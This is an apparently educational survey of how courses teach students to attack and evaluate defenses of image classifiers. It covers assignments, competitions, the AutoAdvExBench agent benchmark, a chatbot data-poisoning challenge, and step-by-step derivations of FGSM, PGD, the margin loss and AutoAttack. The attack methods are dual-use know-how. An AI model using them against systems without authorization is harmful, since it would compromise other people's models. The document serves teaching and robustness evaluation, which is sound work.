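In the 2024 National Taiwan University homework, which may include hidden filters, students receive 500 CIFAR-100 images, five from each class, and can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. They hand in the altered images, which the instructors test on five models. The homework calls this a gray-box attack because students know which public collection the models come from, but not which models or filters the instructors picked.

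Students can't compute gradients through a system they don't have, so they need substitutes. A sensible approach is to attack several models from the collection at once, with a likely filter such as JPEG compression in front of them, and then test the images on models left out of the attack. The instructors suggest reporting such experiments, including accuracy on substitute models and against popular defenses. Students learn to estimate how well an attack will work against a system they haven't seen, but not why a particular defense fails, because they have no particular defense to study. For the same reason, their attack isn't adaptive in the strict sense.

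In the 2024 assignment, half of the ten points depend on the models' accuracy. The other half depend on a report of up to four pages, in which students have to explain their mixture of attacks. The instructors grade it on novelty, clarity and completeness of evaluation. A 2021 homework in a machine learning course at National Taiwan University used accuracy as the only metric, on 200 CIFAR-10 images at the same budget, so a student could do well with a lucky mixture of attacks without explaining it.

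National Taiwan University's *Homework 2* (2024) sets a harder goal for the attacker but includes no defense. Students first try to perturb 500 images, by at most 4/255, so that the averaged predictions of five named models label them all as apples. They then look for a single perturbation of at most 12/255 that fools another model on 200 different images. The first task is worth one point and the second four. Both are demanding optimization problems, but students don't have to work out why an attack is failing against a defense.

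### Reproducing and evaluating published work

Swarthmore College states a more ambitious goal for its fall 2026 seminar CS 91R, which is for students to learn to reproduce a classical attack and "evaluate a documented defense". A student could do the evaluation by rerunning the attack from the defense's own paper or by building a new attack to defeat it. The lab on attacking trained models comes in the second week and lasts six days, which is too short to break most defenses. That week's two readings are the papers that introduced FGSM and PGD adversarial training, so students don't start with the record of failed defenses.

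Swarthmore's final project is a better place for students to break a published defense. They have seven weeks between the proposal and the paper, with a literature review, two checkpoints and a round of peer review in between. The professor also advises students to note the threat model, the assumptions and one thing they would test in every paper they read. This practice is easy to add to a course and is close to what a reviewer of a defense paper has to do.

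At TU Berlin, students in a project course re-implement recent attacks and defenses, evaluate them and design improvements. A student who rewrites a defense from scratch has to settle every detail that the paper leaves vague. However, an attack that defeats the student's version may have exploited a mistake in the rewriting. To rule this out, the student has to match the paper's reported accuracy first or repeat the attack on the original code. Students who prefer to design an improved defense could skip the attack, but someone else would then need to test their work.

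Some projects make evaluating a defense optional. In Carleton College's *That's still a stop sign!*, a group project from 2023–24, students implement two or three attacks on existing models and evaluate one defense if they have time. The advisor, Anna Rafferty, expects the defense evaluation to be less thorough than the work on attacks. The reading list includes Carlini and Wagner's paper on the ten detectors, so students who run out of time can still see what a serious evaluation involves.

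In open-ended research projects, students may break a published defense but don't have to. CISPA's *Course Project* (2023), from a course on robust machine learning, lists rigorous evaluation of a model's robustness among its suggested topics. Students must also explain in the final report which planned work they didn't finish and why, so a failed attack can still produce a useful report. In *IST 597* (2026), a graduate seminar at Penn State, the project should offer "a novel and sound solution to an interesting problem". A student who wants to break a defense would have to persuade the instructor that this counts as a solution. For each class, though, students write a one-page summary that covers the assigned papers' shortcomings.

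National Taiwan University's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2025) lists the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients as reading. Students earn half their grade from a group project and the rest from written critiques, a presentation and questions in class. They may tackle an open problem without solving it, so an attempt to break a defense would fit. They may also choose a literature survey, so a student can pass without attacking a defended model.

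### Defenses written to be broken

In 2020, Carlini and Kurakin wrote Google's self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness. In its exercises, students break defenses from the research literature that have been rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 24 of these implementations in *AutoAdvExBench* and compared them to capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that players solve to obtain a hidden code called a flag.

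The simplification lets students concentrate on one idea at a time. Because each program is short and readable, they can spend most of their effort finding out why an attack fails and how to change it, skills that the notebook and library assignments leave out. Working through many small defenses also exposes them to more kinds of failure than a single semester-long project would. SecML-Torch's tutorial on k-winners-take-all is similar but more guided, since it also supplies the attack.

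An exercise in breaking defenses doesn't expose students to messy research code, which may be badly documented and contain several components with no obvious sign of which one matters. More importantly, students can assume that the exercise has a solution, whereas someone who has attacked a new defense for a week without success doesn't know whether to keep going.

*AutoAdvExBench* tested AI agents, not students, but its results give some idea of how much difficulty the simplification removes. In 2025, an agent broke 75% of the simplified defenses but only 13% of the defenses in original research code. Agents have become much more capable since then. Part of the gap may come from the defenses themselves, because the research set includes some adversarial training, which is hard to break even when the code is clean. A student who finishes the exercises may still not be ready for a research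 repository.

Carlini's screen recording can help with that transition because it shows someone working with the defense's code for the first time. Carlini spends 44 minutes on setup and a baseline attack before matching the defense paper's results, and starts a stronger attack after 59 minutes. After the first success, Carlini checks the altered images on a clean copy of the defense's code. Students who only watch make none of these decisions, so an instructor might pause the recording before each step and ask them to propose what to do next.

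### Competitions

Competitions give students opponents who want their defenses to survive. They vary in how much the attacker knows and whether entrants must explain their results. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) was for security practitioners, who tried to evade machine learning models of the kind used in cybersecurity. Such a contest trains people to think like attackers and gives them a clear measure of success, but it doesn't give them a published accuracy figure to reproduce or refute.

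In *Maestro* (2023), Geleta, Xu and colleagues describe a competition platform they built for courses at the University of California, Irvine. Students submit code that attacks or defends image classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the platform runs it against hidden models and posts the scores on a leaderboard. The work has three phases. In the attack phase, students try to lower the models' accuracy. In the defense phase, the platform tests their defenses with FGSM and PGD. In the final "war" phase, it runs each submission against the best attacks or defenses from the earlier phases. In an additional attack project, students may use any method against a defense selected for them, which is close to the second stage of the assignment this report covers.

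A defense that masks its gradients could do very well in the defense phase, which is the same risk that weak evaluations in published papers carry. Students know which kinds of attack to expect and may submit as often as they like before the deadline, so they can keep adjusting a defense until those attacks fail. The war phase adds a wider range of attacks, but students wrote the earlier ones before seeing the new defenses. To build an adaptive attack, a team would need to study its opponent's code, and Geleta and colleagues don't describe any exchange of code between teams.

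The scoring also differs from a research evaluation. An attack's score combines the drop in accuracy with the size of the perturbation, the running time and the number of queries to the model. This teaches students to weigh an attack's effect against the perturbation, time and queries it needs. But a team can gain points by making its attack faster, and a high total doesn't show that a defense fails at a fixed budget. An instructor who wants the competition to teach evaluation could release the defenses' code before a last round of attacks, fix the budget, and give credit for explaining why a defense failed.

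### Which courses require an adaptive attack

None of these university courses explicitly requires every student to build an adaptive attack against a specific published defense. The self-study course comes closest because it uses simplified versions of published defenses. The table compares the main formats.

| Course or platform | What students do with a defense | Adaptive attack on a published defense |
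|---|---|---|
| Princeton University, ECE 432 | Complete and run PatchGuard | Optional |
| University of Idaho | Apply adversarial training and test it on old adversarial images | Not required |
| Vérine and Delattre | Apply adversarial training, then analyze defenses of their choice | Possible |
| Boenisch | Train a robust model for the instructors to attack | Not required |
| National Taiwan University, Homework 1, 2024 | Attack models that may have undisclosed filters | Not possible in the strict sense |
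| Swarthmore College, CS 91R | Evaluate a documented defense | Possible, depending on what counts as evaluation |
| TU Berlin | Re-implement and evaluate recent techniques | Possible |
| Carleton College | Evaluate one defense if time permits | Not required |
| Google's self-study course | Break rewritten versions of published defenses | Yes, in simplified form |
| Geleta and colleagues, attack project | Attack a selected defense by any method | Possible |

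The table covers a small number of courses with public materials. Many instructors keep their assignments behind a login, and a short course description may leave out the most demanding part of the work. The table therefore can't show how common it is for courses to assign students to break published defenses, or whether that is changing.

### What students reported and what they could do

The evidence on learning is thin. Geleta and colleagues surveyed 147 undergraduates who used Maestro in 2022, 70 in the winter quarter and 77 in the spring. In an anonymous questionnaire at the end of the course, students mostly rated their agreement on a five-point scale with statements such as "I feel that I developed the ability to solve real AI problems." The median answer to most questions was "agree". Students in the spring group especially liked the options to sort the leaderboard and look up their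 earlier submissions.

Geleta and colleagues conclude that the game elements played a crucial role in effective learning. Their main evidence is that students who approved of the game elements also tended to feel they had gained skills. But a student who enjoyed the course for any reason would probably report both. The study had no skill test, no baseline measurement and no comparison group. The questionnaire also asked both the winter and spring groups whether leaderboards had made them work harder, but the Maestro leaderboard came out only in the spring, so some of the winter answers may reflect general goodwill towards the course.

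Geleta and colleagues did not compare courses of different lengths, so their study does not support their suggestion that Maestro would suit a course of any length. They based it on their finding that students' views of the workload were unrelated to their views of the platform. The platform collected better evidence of skill than the questionnaire did, because it kept every submission with its scores. The researchers could have used these records to check whether a student's attacks improved, but they would also have needed new targets at the end to separate learning from repeated tries at the same hidden models.

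In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) observed students' performance, but only 15 took part. They recruited Carnegie Mellon University students who described themselves as security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and paid each $50 for an hour. Eleven were master's students, and about 93% of the participants had played capture-the-flag before. Each participant had 15 minutes for each of two challenges and answered questions about their attitudes before and afterward.

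In the beginner's challenge, participants typed in sentences to train a text classifier until its confidence on six test cases rose above 80%. In the advanced challenge, they tried to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would mistake one kind of cookie for another product. Twelve of the 15 participants solved the beginner's challenge, which involved training a model as intended. Nobody solved the advanced one, so no participant completed an attack. Neither task involved adversarial examples or a published defense.

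The participants' attitudes changed a little. Afterward, more of them agreed that capture-the-flag exercises are a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. Their interest in machine learning stayed high, but they became slightly less enthusiastic about capture-the-flag as a way to learn security. Kakkad and colleagues had no control group, and enthusiasts who volunteer are likely to respond more favorably than students in a required class.

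Reported skill needs to be kept separate from measured skill. About 53% of the participants said that 15 minutes was enough for the advanced challenge, although none of them had solved it. A course survey covering only pace and difficulty would not have revealed this failure.

The two studies give some reason to think that students enjoy attacking and defending models. Neither tests whether students can tell if an experiment justifies a claim of robustness, or shows whether breaking one defense makes them better at judging the next.

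### How to test for evaluation rigor

An instructor with a large class could test whether breaking a published defense teaches students to judge new ones. Students would judge defense papers they have never seen, once before the assignment and once after it. In between, half the students, chosen at random, would break a published defense, while the other half would spend the same number of hours on standard attacks and adversarial training. Without this comparison group, any improvement might come from the lectures or from taking a similar test twice. The groups could swap assignments after the second test, so that nobody misses the more ambitious one.

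The papers in the test need careful selection. If they all describe defenses that later failed, a student can get a perfect score by distrusting everything. If the sound papers are all about adversarial training, a student can pick them out by recognizing the method. One solution is to write two versions of the same paper that differ in the evaluation, and give each student only one. ME-Net with adversarial training would suit this, since one version could report the original attack and its 50% result, and the other could report the later attack and its 32% result.

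For each paper, students would estimate the probability that a good adaptive attack could lower the reported accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The Brier score is a simple way to grade these estimates. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the accuracy falls that far and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If half the reported figures hold up, a student who is certain that all of them will fail averages 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 averaged by a student who answers 50% every time.

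Students would also name the most serious weakness in the evaluation and propose the next experiment. Graders would compare these answers with the published re-evaluation without knowing the student's group or whether the answer came from the first or second test. The study would need two sets of papers of similar difficulty, with half the students starting on each set. Students should take the tests in a supervised room without internet access, because many of the breaks are easy to look up, and should mark any paper they recognize.

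By the usual calculation, a study needs about 64 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first test reduces this to about 41 per group. Students who work in teams influence one another, so the instructor would have to assign whole teams at random and recruit more students. The 147 students in the Maestro courses might have been enough, but a study of 15 people would reliably detect only a very large effect.

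A practical test could run alongside the written one. Every student would have the same fixed number of hours to attack the same unfamiliar defense, and the instructor would compare the robust accuracy remaining after each attack with the lowest known figure for that defense. Results on the two tests could easily differ, since students might get better at attacking defenses without getting better at reading other people's evaluations, or the reverse. If both groups improved equally on both tests, instructors would have little reason to prefer the longer, harder assignment for teaching evaluation.

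## Choosing a defense and getting it to run

A student who picks the wrong defense can spend most of a semester installing software, or end up attacking a claim too vague to refute. Checking the five criteria below in order rules out most bad choices before anyone writes an attack.

### What to look for

The paper needs a precise threat model, and some gaps are easy to overlook. For example, a few defenses process images in batches, so the label of one image can depend on the others. If the paper doesn't specify whether an attacker controls one image or the whole batch, the student can't tell what would count as a break.

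The defense also needs to claim a specific robust accuracy on a named dataset at a named budget, and the figure must be high enough that an attack could lower it substantially. One defense that Croce and colleagues tested in 2022 corrects a network's internal signals as they pass from layer to layer. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11% at the usual budget of 8/255, so there was little to refute. Croce and colleagues instead attacked the stronger claim of 34.5% at 2/255 and measured 5.6%.

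The third requirement is public code with trained weights. When Athalye and colleagues studied the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating them. Without the weights, a student has to train the model, which can take days, and may end up with a different model from the paper's. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues also ask developers for a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an input. Research code often lacks one because its developers wrote it to run their own experiments quickly. Code that isn't public is worth requesting, since Tramèr and colleagues got the code for all thirteen of the defenses they studied, either publicly or on request.

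The defense also has to be fast. An attack repeats a forward pass, in which the defended model classifies the image, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, hundreds of times per image. Some defenses that optimize at test time take hundreds of times as long as their underlying networks to classify an image, which makes them impractical for most students to attack.

Finally, the student should be able to write a paragraph explaining what the defense does to an image and why this should stop an attack. Complicated defenses aren't always harder to break, since Tramèr and colleagues often found that only one or two components mattered, but a beginner may need weeks to identify them. A good first target has just one of the features that RobustBench excludes (zero gradients, randomness or optimization during classification), so the student faces a single clear obstacle.

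### How few defenses run

To build *AutoAdvExBench*, their 2025 benchmark for AI agents, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers on arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post their work.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Collect almost every paper on the site | 612,495 |
| Use a simple text classifier to find work on adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| Use a language model to pick out possible defenses | 1,652 |
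| Check by hand for real defenses with public code and distinct ideas | 211 |
| Try to run the code, spending a few hours on each | 46 |

The 46 papers correspond to 40 code repositories and 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and outsiders have re-implemented others.

Only the last step tested whether the code runs, and about 22% of the papers that reached it passed. The overall figure of 3% (46 of 1,652) understates the share of defenses that run, because the earlier steps affected the count for other reasons. The language model filter was deliberately lenient and let through many papers that weren't about defenses, and the check by hand removed near-duplicates, including most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training.

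The paper lists all 46 defenses and is a good place to start looking, because someone has already gotten each one to run. The list includes k-winners-take-all, mixup inference, error-correcting codes and thermometer encoding.

### Old libraries and missing instructions

Most of the failures happened because the code needed outdated libraries or came without instructions for installing it or training the model. Even among the defenses that ran, 16 used TensorFlow 1, a version of Google's machine learning library that Google replaced in 2019, so a beginner is better off with a PyTorch repository if one is available.

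Security research in general has the same problem. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine learning papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. About 60% came without code, and 56% of the available code didn't run after up to an hour of debugging. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), which reuses their data, only 20% of the repositories Olszewski and colleagues tested reproduced their papers' results.

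Recent code can also be hard to run, even when independent reviewers have already reproduced its results. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes a study of 97 software packages that had passed such a review. Twelve were missing or incomplete, and another 23 needed special hardware or software. Forty-three of the remaining 62 ran within an hour, but only 23 of those needed less than ten minutes of active work. Three packages that worked when the researchers first tried them had stopped working four months later.

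An instructor should therefore test a repository shortly before the course starts and then freeze it. The usual way is to build a container, a sealed-off software environment with the exact version of every library, and give every student the same copy. The container also provides some protection against unsafe code. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that reviewers of research code check whether it works, which doesn't establish that a stranger can run it safely. Old PyTorch weight files are a particular risk because loading one can execute hidden code.

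When something fails, the student should repair the environment without changing the defense. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) applied a similar rule to 18 security papers. The researchers installed missing libraries but didn't touch the code that produced or judged the results. Ten of the 18 packages ran. Installing the libraries took between 7 seconds and a little over two minutes, so it makes sense to try this first. Sometimes a student has to edit the defense, for example because a library function no longer exists. The student should record every such edit, since an attack might succeed only because of a bug the edit introduced.

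The first sign of success is a clean accuracy that matches the paper's. This check should cover the whole test set, because on a sample of 1,000 images chance can move a 90% accuracy by about two points. Small differences are normal, and Croce and colleagues found that changing library versions moved the clean accuracy of an ImageNet model by up to 0.16 points. A gap of several points more often means the student has loaded the wrong weights or scaled the pixel values incorrectly, such as by passing values from 0 to 255 to a network that takes values from 0 to 1.

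If the code never runs, the student has learned nothing about whether the defense works. Carlini and colleagues say they don't consider the papers they couldn't run to be wrong, and that in many cases they failed to set up a suitable environment. Running the code doesn't confirm the paper's claim either, because, as Olszewski and colleagues note, a mistake in the original code will carry over into any reproduction that uses it. A student who gets the published robust accuracy from the published script has confirmed that the script produces that number, but may have reproduced a faulty attack.

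### Simplified, already broken or unbroken

Simplified re-implementations, such as those in Google's self-study course, are the quickest to start on. But breaking one doesn't refute the original paper, because the simplified version may leave something out or use worse settings. Carlini and colleagues give the same warning about the attacks in their benchmark.

If students work from the original repository of a defense that has already been broken, they get experience with real research code, and the grader can compare their results with the published re-evaluation. The risk is that students will copy the attack, since Tramèr and colleagues published attack code for all thirteen defenses they evaluated, along with a detailed account of how they found each attack. They encourage readers to pause after the description of each defense and think about how to attack it. An instructor can enforce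 that pause by collecting a written hypothesis and a first attempt before students may open the re-evaluation. Another option is to retrain the defense on a different dataset, so that students have to understand the published attack well enough to adapt it, although the published figure then no longer applies.

Swarthmore College bars students from using code they find online and requires them to be able to explain every line they submit. Code distributed in class is an exception, so an instructor with a similar rule should hand out the defense's repository as course material.

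A defense with no published break is the most realistic target. A student who breaks it has found something new, but a failed attack leaves open whether the defense works. The lack of a published break is weak evidence that it does, because often nobody has tried to break it. RobustML, a website that collects robustness claims and outside attempts to refute them, has received few attempts, according to Croce and colleagues. Researchers have little incentive to make them. Carlini and colleagues observe that academics don't usually count breaking one defense as a research contribution, and that published attack papers tend to break many at once.

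For most courses, the best main target is a repository with a known break, after a warm-up on a simplified defense. Unbroken defenses are better left to students who have already broken a defense and have a whole semester for the project.

### A control that should hold up

If every defense in a course is broken, students may conclude that every defense can be. Each student should therefore also attack a control, an adversarially trained model that has withstood years of attacks. The model of Mądry and colleagues is a natural candidate. When Croce and colleagues wrote their RobustBench paper, the best and second-best attacks on that model differed by only 0.03 percentage points, which suggests that a stronger attack would have improved little on them.

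The RobustBench model collection makes this easy because two lines of code download and load a model. A small model is best because students will attack it repeatedly. For example, the ResNet-18 listed as Addepalli2022Efficient_RN18 has 85.71% clean accuracy and 52.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The instructor should explain that "holding up" means staying near the listed robust accuracy, because this model still gets nearly half of the attacked images wrong. If the defense adds a component to an adversarially trained network, the network without it can serve as the control.

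The control also helps check the student's code, especially if the student attacks an undefended model too. RobustBench includes an undefended model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. If an attack can't bring that model's accuracy close to zero, the attack is broken. If it pushes the control's accuracy far below 52%, the most likely explanation is that the altered images exceed the budget. An attack that passes both tests may still be too weak for the target, but the student can rule out the most basic mistakes.

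### The compute budget

If the defense is random, the attack has to average the gradient over several random draws at each step. With 1,000 images, 100 steps and 20 draws per step, that takes 1,000 × 100 × 20 = 2 million forward passes and as many backward passes.

An example in RobustBench's instructions gives a rough idea of the running time. A standard 100-step attack on 46 images takes 10.3 seconds on a mid-sized network, or about 450 gradients per second. At that speed, 2 million gradients take about 74 minutes. Speeds vary widely, so students should time a few batches on their own hardware. The table shows the effect of cutting each factor to a fifth.

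| Images | Steps | Draws | Gradients | Time | What the student loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 74 minutes | Nothing (full run) |
| 200 | 100 | 20 | 400,000 | 15 minutes | Precision: the margin of error around 50% grows from about 3 to 7 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 400,000 | 15 minutes | Attack strength: the attack may stop too early |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 400,000 | 15 minutes | Attack strength: random noise in the gradient more than doubles |

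Each cut saves the same amount of time but affects the results differently. With fewer images, the measured accuracy is less precise but equally likely to be too high or too low. With fewer steps or draws, the attack is weaker, so the defense looks better than it is. Students should therefore cut the number of images first. Running the attack on fifty images with the full number of steps and draws takes less than four minutes, so students can try many ideas in an afternoon and run all 1,000 images once the attack works.

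An attack can also skip images that the model already gets wrong, which saves a lot of time when a defense is weak. Repeating the attack from new starting points adds time. Five starts would need up to 10 million gradients, or about six hours.

The estimate assumes that the defense is no slower than an ordinary network. The purifier needed 176 times as much computation as its underlying network. If its gradients were slower by the same factor, the 74-minute run would take nine days. If each student in a class of 30 makes 20 full runs, the class will use about 740 hours of GPU time even on a fast defense.

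### Permission

Students should attack only models that the course supplies, that they own, or that they have permission to test. Swarthmore's policy also covers systems and datasets, and requires any permission to be explicit and written. It warns that unauthorized testing of live services, including public language model interfaces, can violate their terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

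The student downloads a model that its developers have released and attacks the copy on a personal or university computer, so nobody else's system is involved. Most models in the RobustBench collection have the permissive MIT license, but some have stricter terms, such as a ban on commercial use, so students should check the license first. The instructor can remove any doubt by naming the permitted models in the assignment. Permission to attack a downloaded model doesn't extend to a company's online service, even one that runs the same model, and students shouldn't test their altered images there.

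A student who breaks a defense that nobody has broken before should write to its developers before publishing the result. Tramèr and colleagues did this for all thirteen defenses they attacked, and offered to share their code or altered images so the developers could check the attacks.

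## Reproducing the standard attacks

Once the defense runs and its clean accuracy matches the paper's, the student can start attacking it. If the student begins with a full PGD attack and it fails, they can't tell whether the defense, the gradient or the code caused the failure. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues divide the work into four stages that mirror how a human expert would proceed.

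| Stage | What the student builds | What success confirms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward pass | A function that takes images as arrays of numbers and returns a score for each class | The code runs the whole defense correctly |
| 2. Differentiable forward pass | The same function, now able to return the gradient of the loss for every pixel value | The gradient gets through the defense to the image |
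| 3. One FGSM step | A single change of size ε | The gradient points in a useful direction |
| 4. Many PGD steps | A repeated attack with smaller steps | The direction stays useful as the image changes |

The forward pass has to include every filter and detector in the defense and should give the same labels as the original code on the same images. If the defense is randomized, the scores will differ slightly between runs, so the student should compare accuracy over several hundred images instead. Some of the AI agents that Carlini and colleagues tested had a correct forward pass for a randomized defense but didn't identify it as correct because the outputs didn't match exactly.

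The second stage is often the hardest. If the defense rounds pixel values, for example, the gradient may be zero everywhere, and the student will need a smooth stand-in for the rounding (BPDA, covered with adaptive attacks). A nonzero gradient can also be useless. One agent wrapped a whole defense in a block of code whose "gradient" was the sum of the input pixels. A single FGSM step exposes this kind of mistake, because with a useful gradient it should lower accuracy much more than randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel.

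In early 2025, the best agent on real research code got 31 of 51 implementations through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the fourth. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the pattern of failures is still instructive. Only two of the 40 failures came at the last stage, probably because repeating a single step is usually easy once it works.

### Deriving FGSM

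Let L(x) be the model's loss on image x with its correct label, and let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be the gradient, with one number for each pixel value. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximize each term separately. The best choice is δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. This gives δ = ε × sign(g), the FGSM step of Goodfellow and colleagues, which raises the approximate loss by ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, however small the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step would be proportional to the gradient itself.

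A linear classifier with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), its bias is −0.5, and it gives the label "positive" when the score is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. If each input can change by at most ε, the attacker lowers the score most by decreasing the first and third inputs by ε and increasing the second by ε. This reduces the score by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε.

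| ε | Attacked input | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | Positive |
| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.05 | Positive |
| 0.15 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.05) | −0.125 | Negative |

The label flips once ε passes 0.4/3.5, or about 0.114. If inputs must stay between 0 and 1, the formula stops being exact above ε = 0.2, because the third input can't go below zero. At ε = 0.3 the score falls by 1.0 instead of the 1.05 the formula gives. A student can run this example through the attack code as a first test, since every correct answer is known.

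FGSM finds the exact worst change in this case because the score is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image moves, so the best direction at the starting point may be poor by the end of a full-sized step. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was meant to be fast, not to find the best possible change. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack.

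### PGD as an algorithm

PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget ε and a step size α, the ℓ∞ version goes as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α × sign(gradient) to the image.
4. Project the image back into the allowed region by moving any value that is more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. Then clip to the range 0 to 1 again.
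5. Classify the new image. Save it if the model gets it wrong, or if it has the highest loss so far and no earlier image has fooled the model.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps, then restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any restart fools the model.

On the 0–255 scale with a budget of 8, suppose a pixel value started at 100 and has reached 107. If the next step adds 2, the projection brings it back from 109 to 108. A value that started at 3 can range only from 0 to 11, because pixel values can't be negative.

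The number of steps and the step size have to suit the budget. Starting from the original image, four steps of 2/255 reach the edge of an 8/255 budget only if all four move a pixel value in the same direction. If one goes the other way, the value ends up 4/255 from where it started. With a random start, a value can begin at the bottom of its allowed range and need eight such steps to reach the top, one more than the seven that Mądry and colleagues used in training. Their 20-step test attack allowed 40/255 of movement, which leaves room for changes of direction.

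Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the ten-step attack on the ensemble diversity defense with steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031. Those steps add up to 0.030, so an attack that starts from the original image can't reach the edge of the budget.

Carlini and colleagues found that attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255. They recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, and trying at least ten random starts. Both settings affect attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model at a budget of 0.3 with a step size of 0.01.

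| Attack | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

The last attack needs 50 times as many gradients as the 40-step attack with one start, and lowers accuracy by about four points. The extra computation isn't worthwhile while a student is still debugging, but it is reasonable for the final figure.

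### Targeted attacks and the margin loss

The algorithm above is untargeted. A targeted attack computes the loss on the label the attacker wants and lowers it, so step 3 subtracts α × sign(gradient) instead of adding it. It is easy to forget to change the sign, which makes the attack push the image away from its target.

Targeting each wrong label in turn can also make an untargeted attack stronger, even though any wrong label counts as a success. Lowering the model's confidence in the right answer leads the search in a different direction from raising its confidence in one particular wrong answer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared an untargeted attack from five starting points with the same attack aimed at nine wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version did better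 on 35 of 36 models. It lowered the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model from 48.4% to 35.9%.

The choice of loss can matter even more. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers are trained with. Cross-entropy depends on the model's probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the raw class scores, or logits. If the correct class's logit is 200 higher than all the others, the wrong classes have probabilities so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move the image.

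For an untargeted attack, the Carlini–Wagner margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. If a picture of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, the loss is 3 − 5 = −2. Once the loss rises above zero, the model misclassifies the picture.

Carlini and Wagner used a loss of this kind in 2016 to break defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defense had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time. Pintor and colleagues later rebuilt the defense on MNIST and measured 95% accuracy under ordinary PGD, but only 1% when the attack used the logits. The margin has to be computed from logits rather than probabilities. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), the Carlini–Wagner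 attack succeeded against a small CIFAR-10 network 100% of the time with logits, but only 88.62% of the time with softmax outputs.

The full Carlini–Wagner loss has a confidence setting, κ, which is the lead the wrong label should have before the attack stops increasing it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that an image made with κ = 0 may revert to its correct label after any slight change. Rounding the pixel values to save the image as an ordinary file could be enough.

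Neither the margin loss nor cross-entropy is always better. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps with the margin loss left accuracy one percentage point higher than 20 steps with cross-entropy. Trying both takes little compute, and an image should count as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to choose a loss and a step size for every new defense. It combines four attacks:

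- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- APGD with a targeted loss based on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong labels;
- FAB, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the model's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all four.

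APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region at once. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the best image so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change at that check. Because the step size adjusts automatically, the user has to choose only the number of steps.

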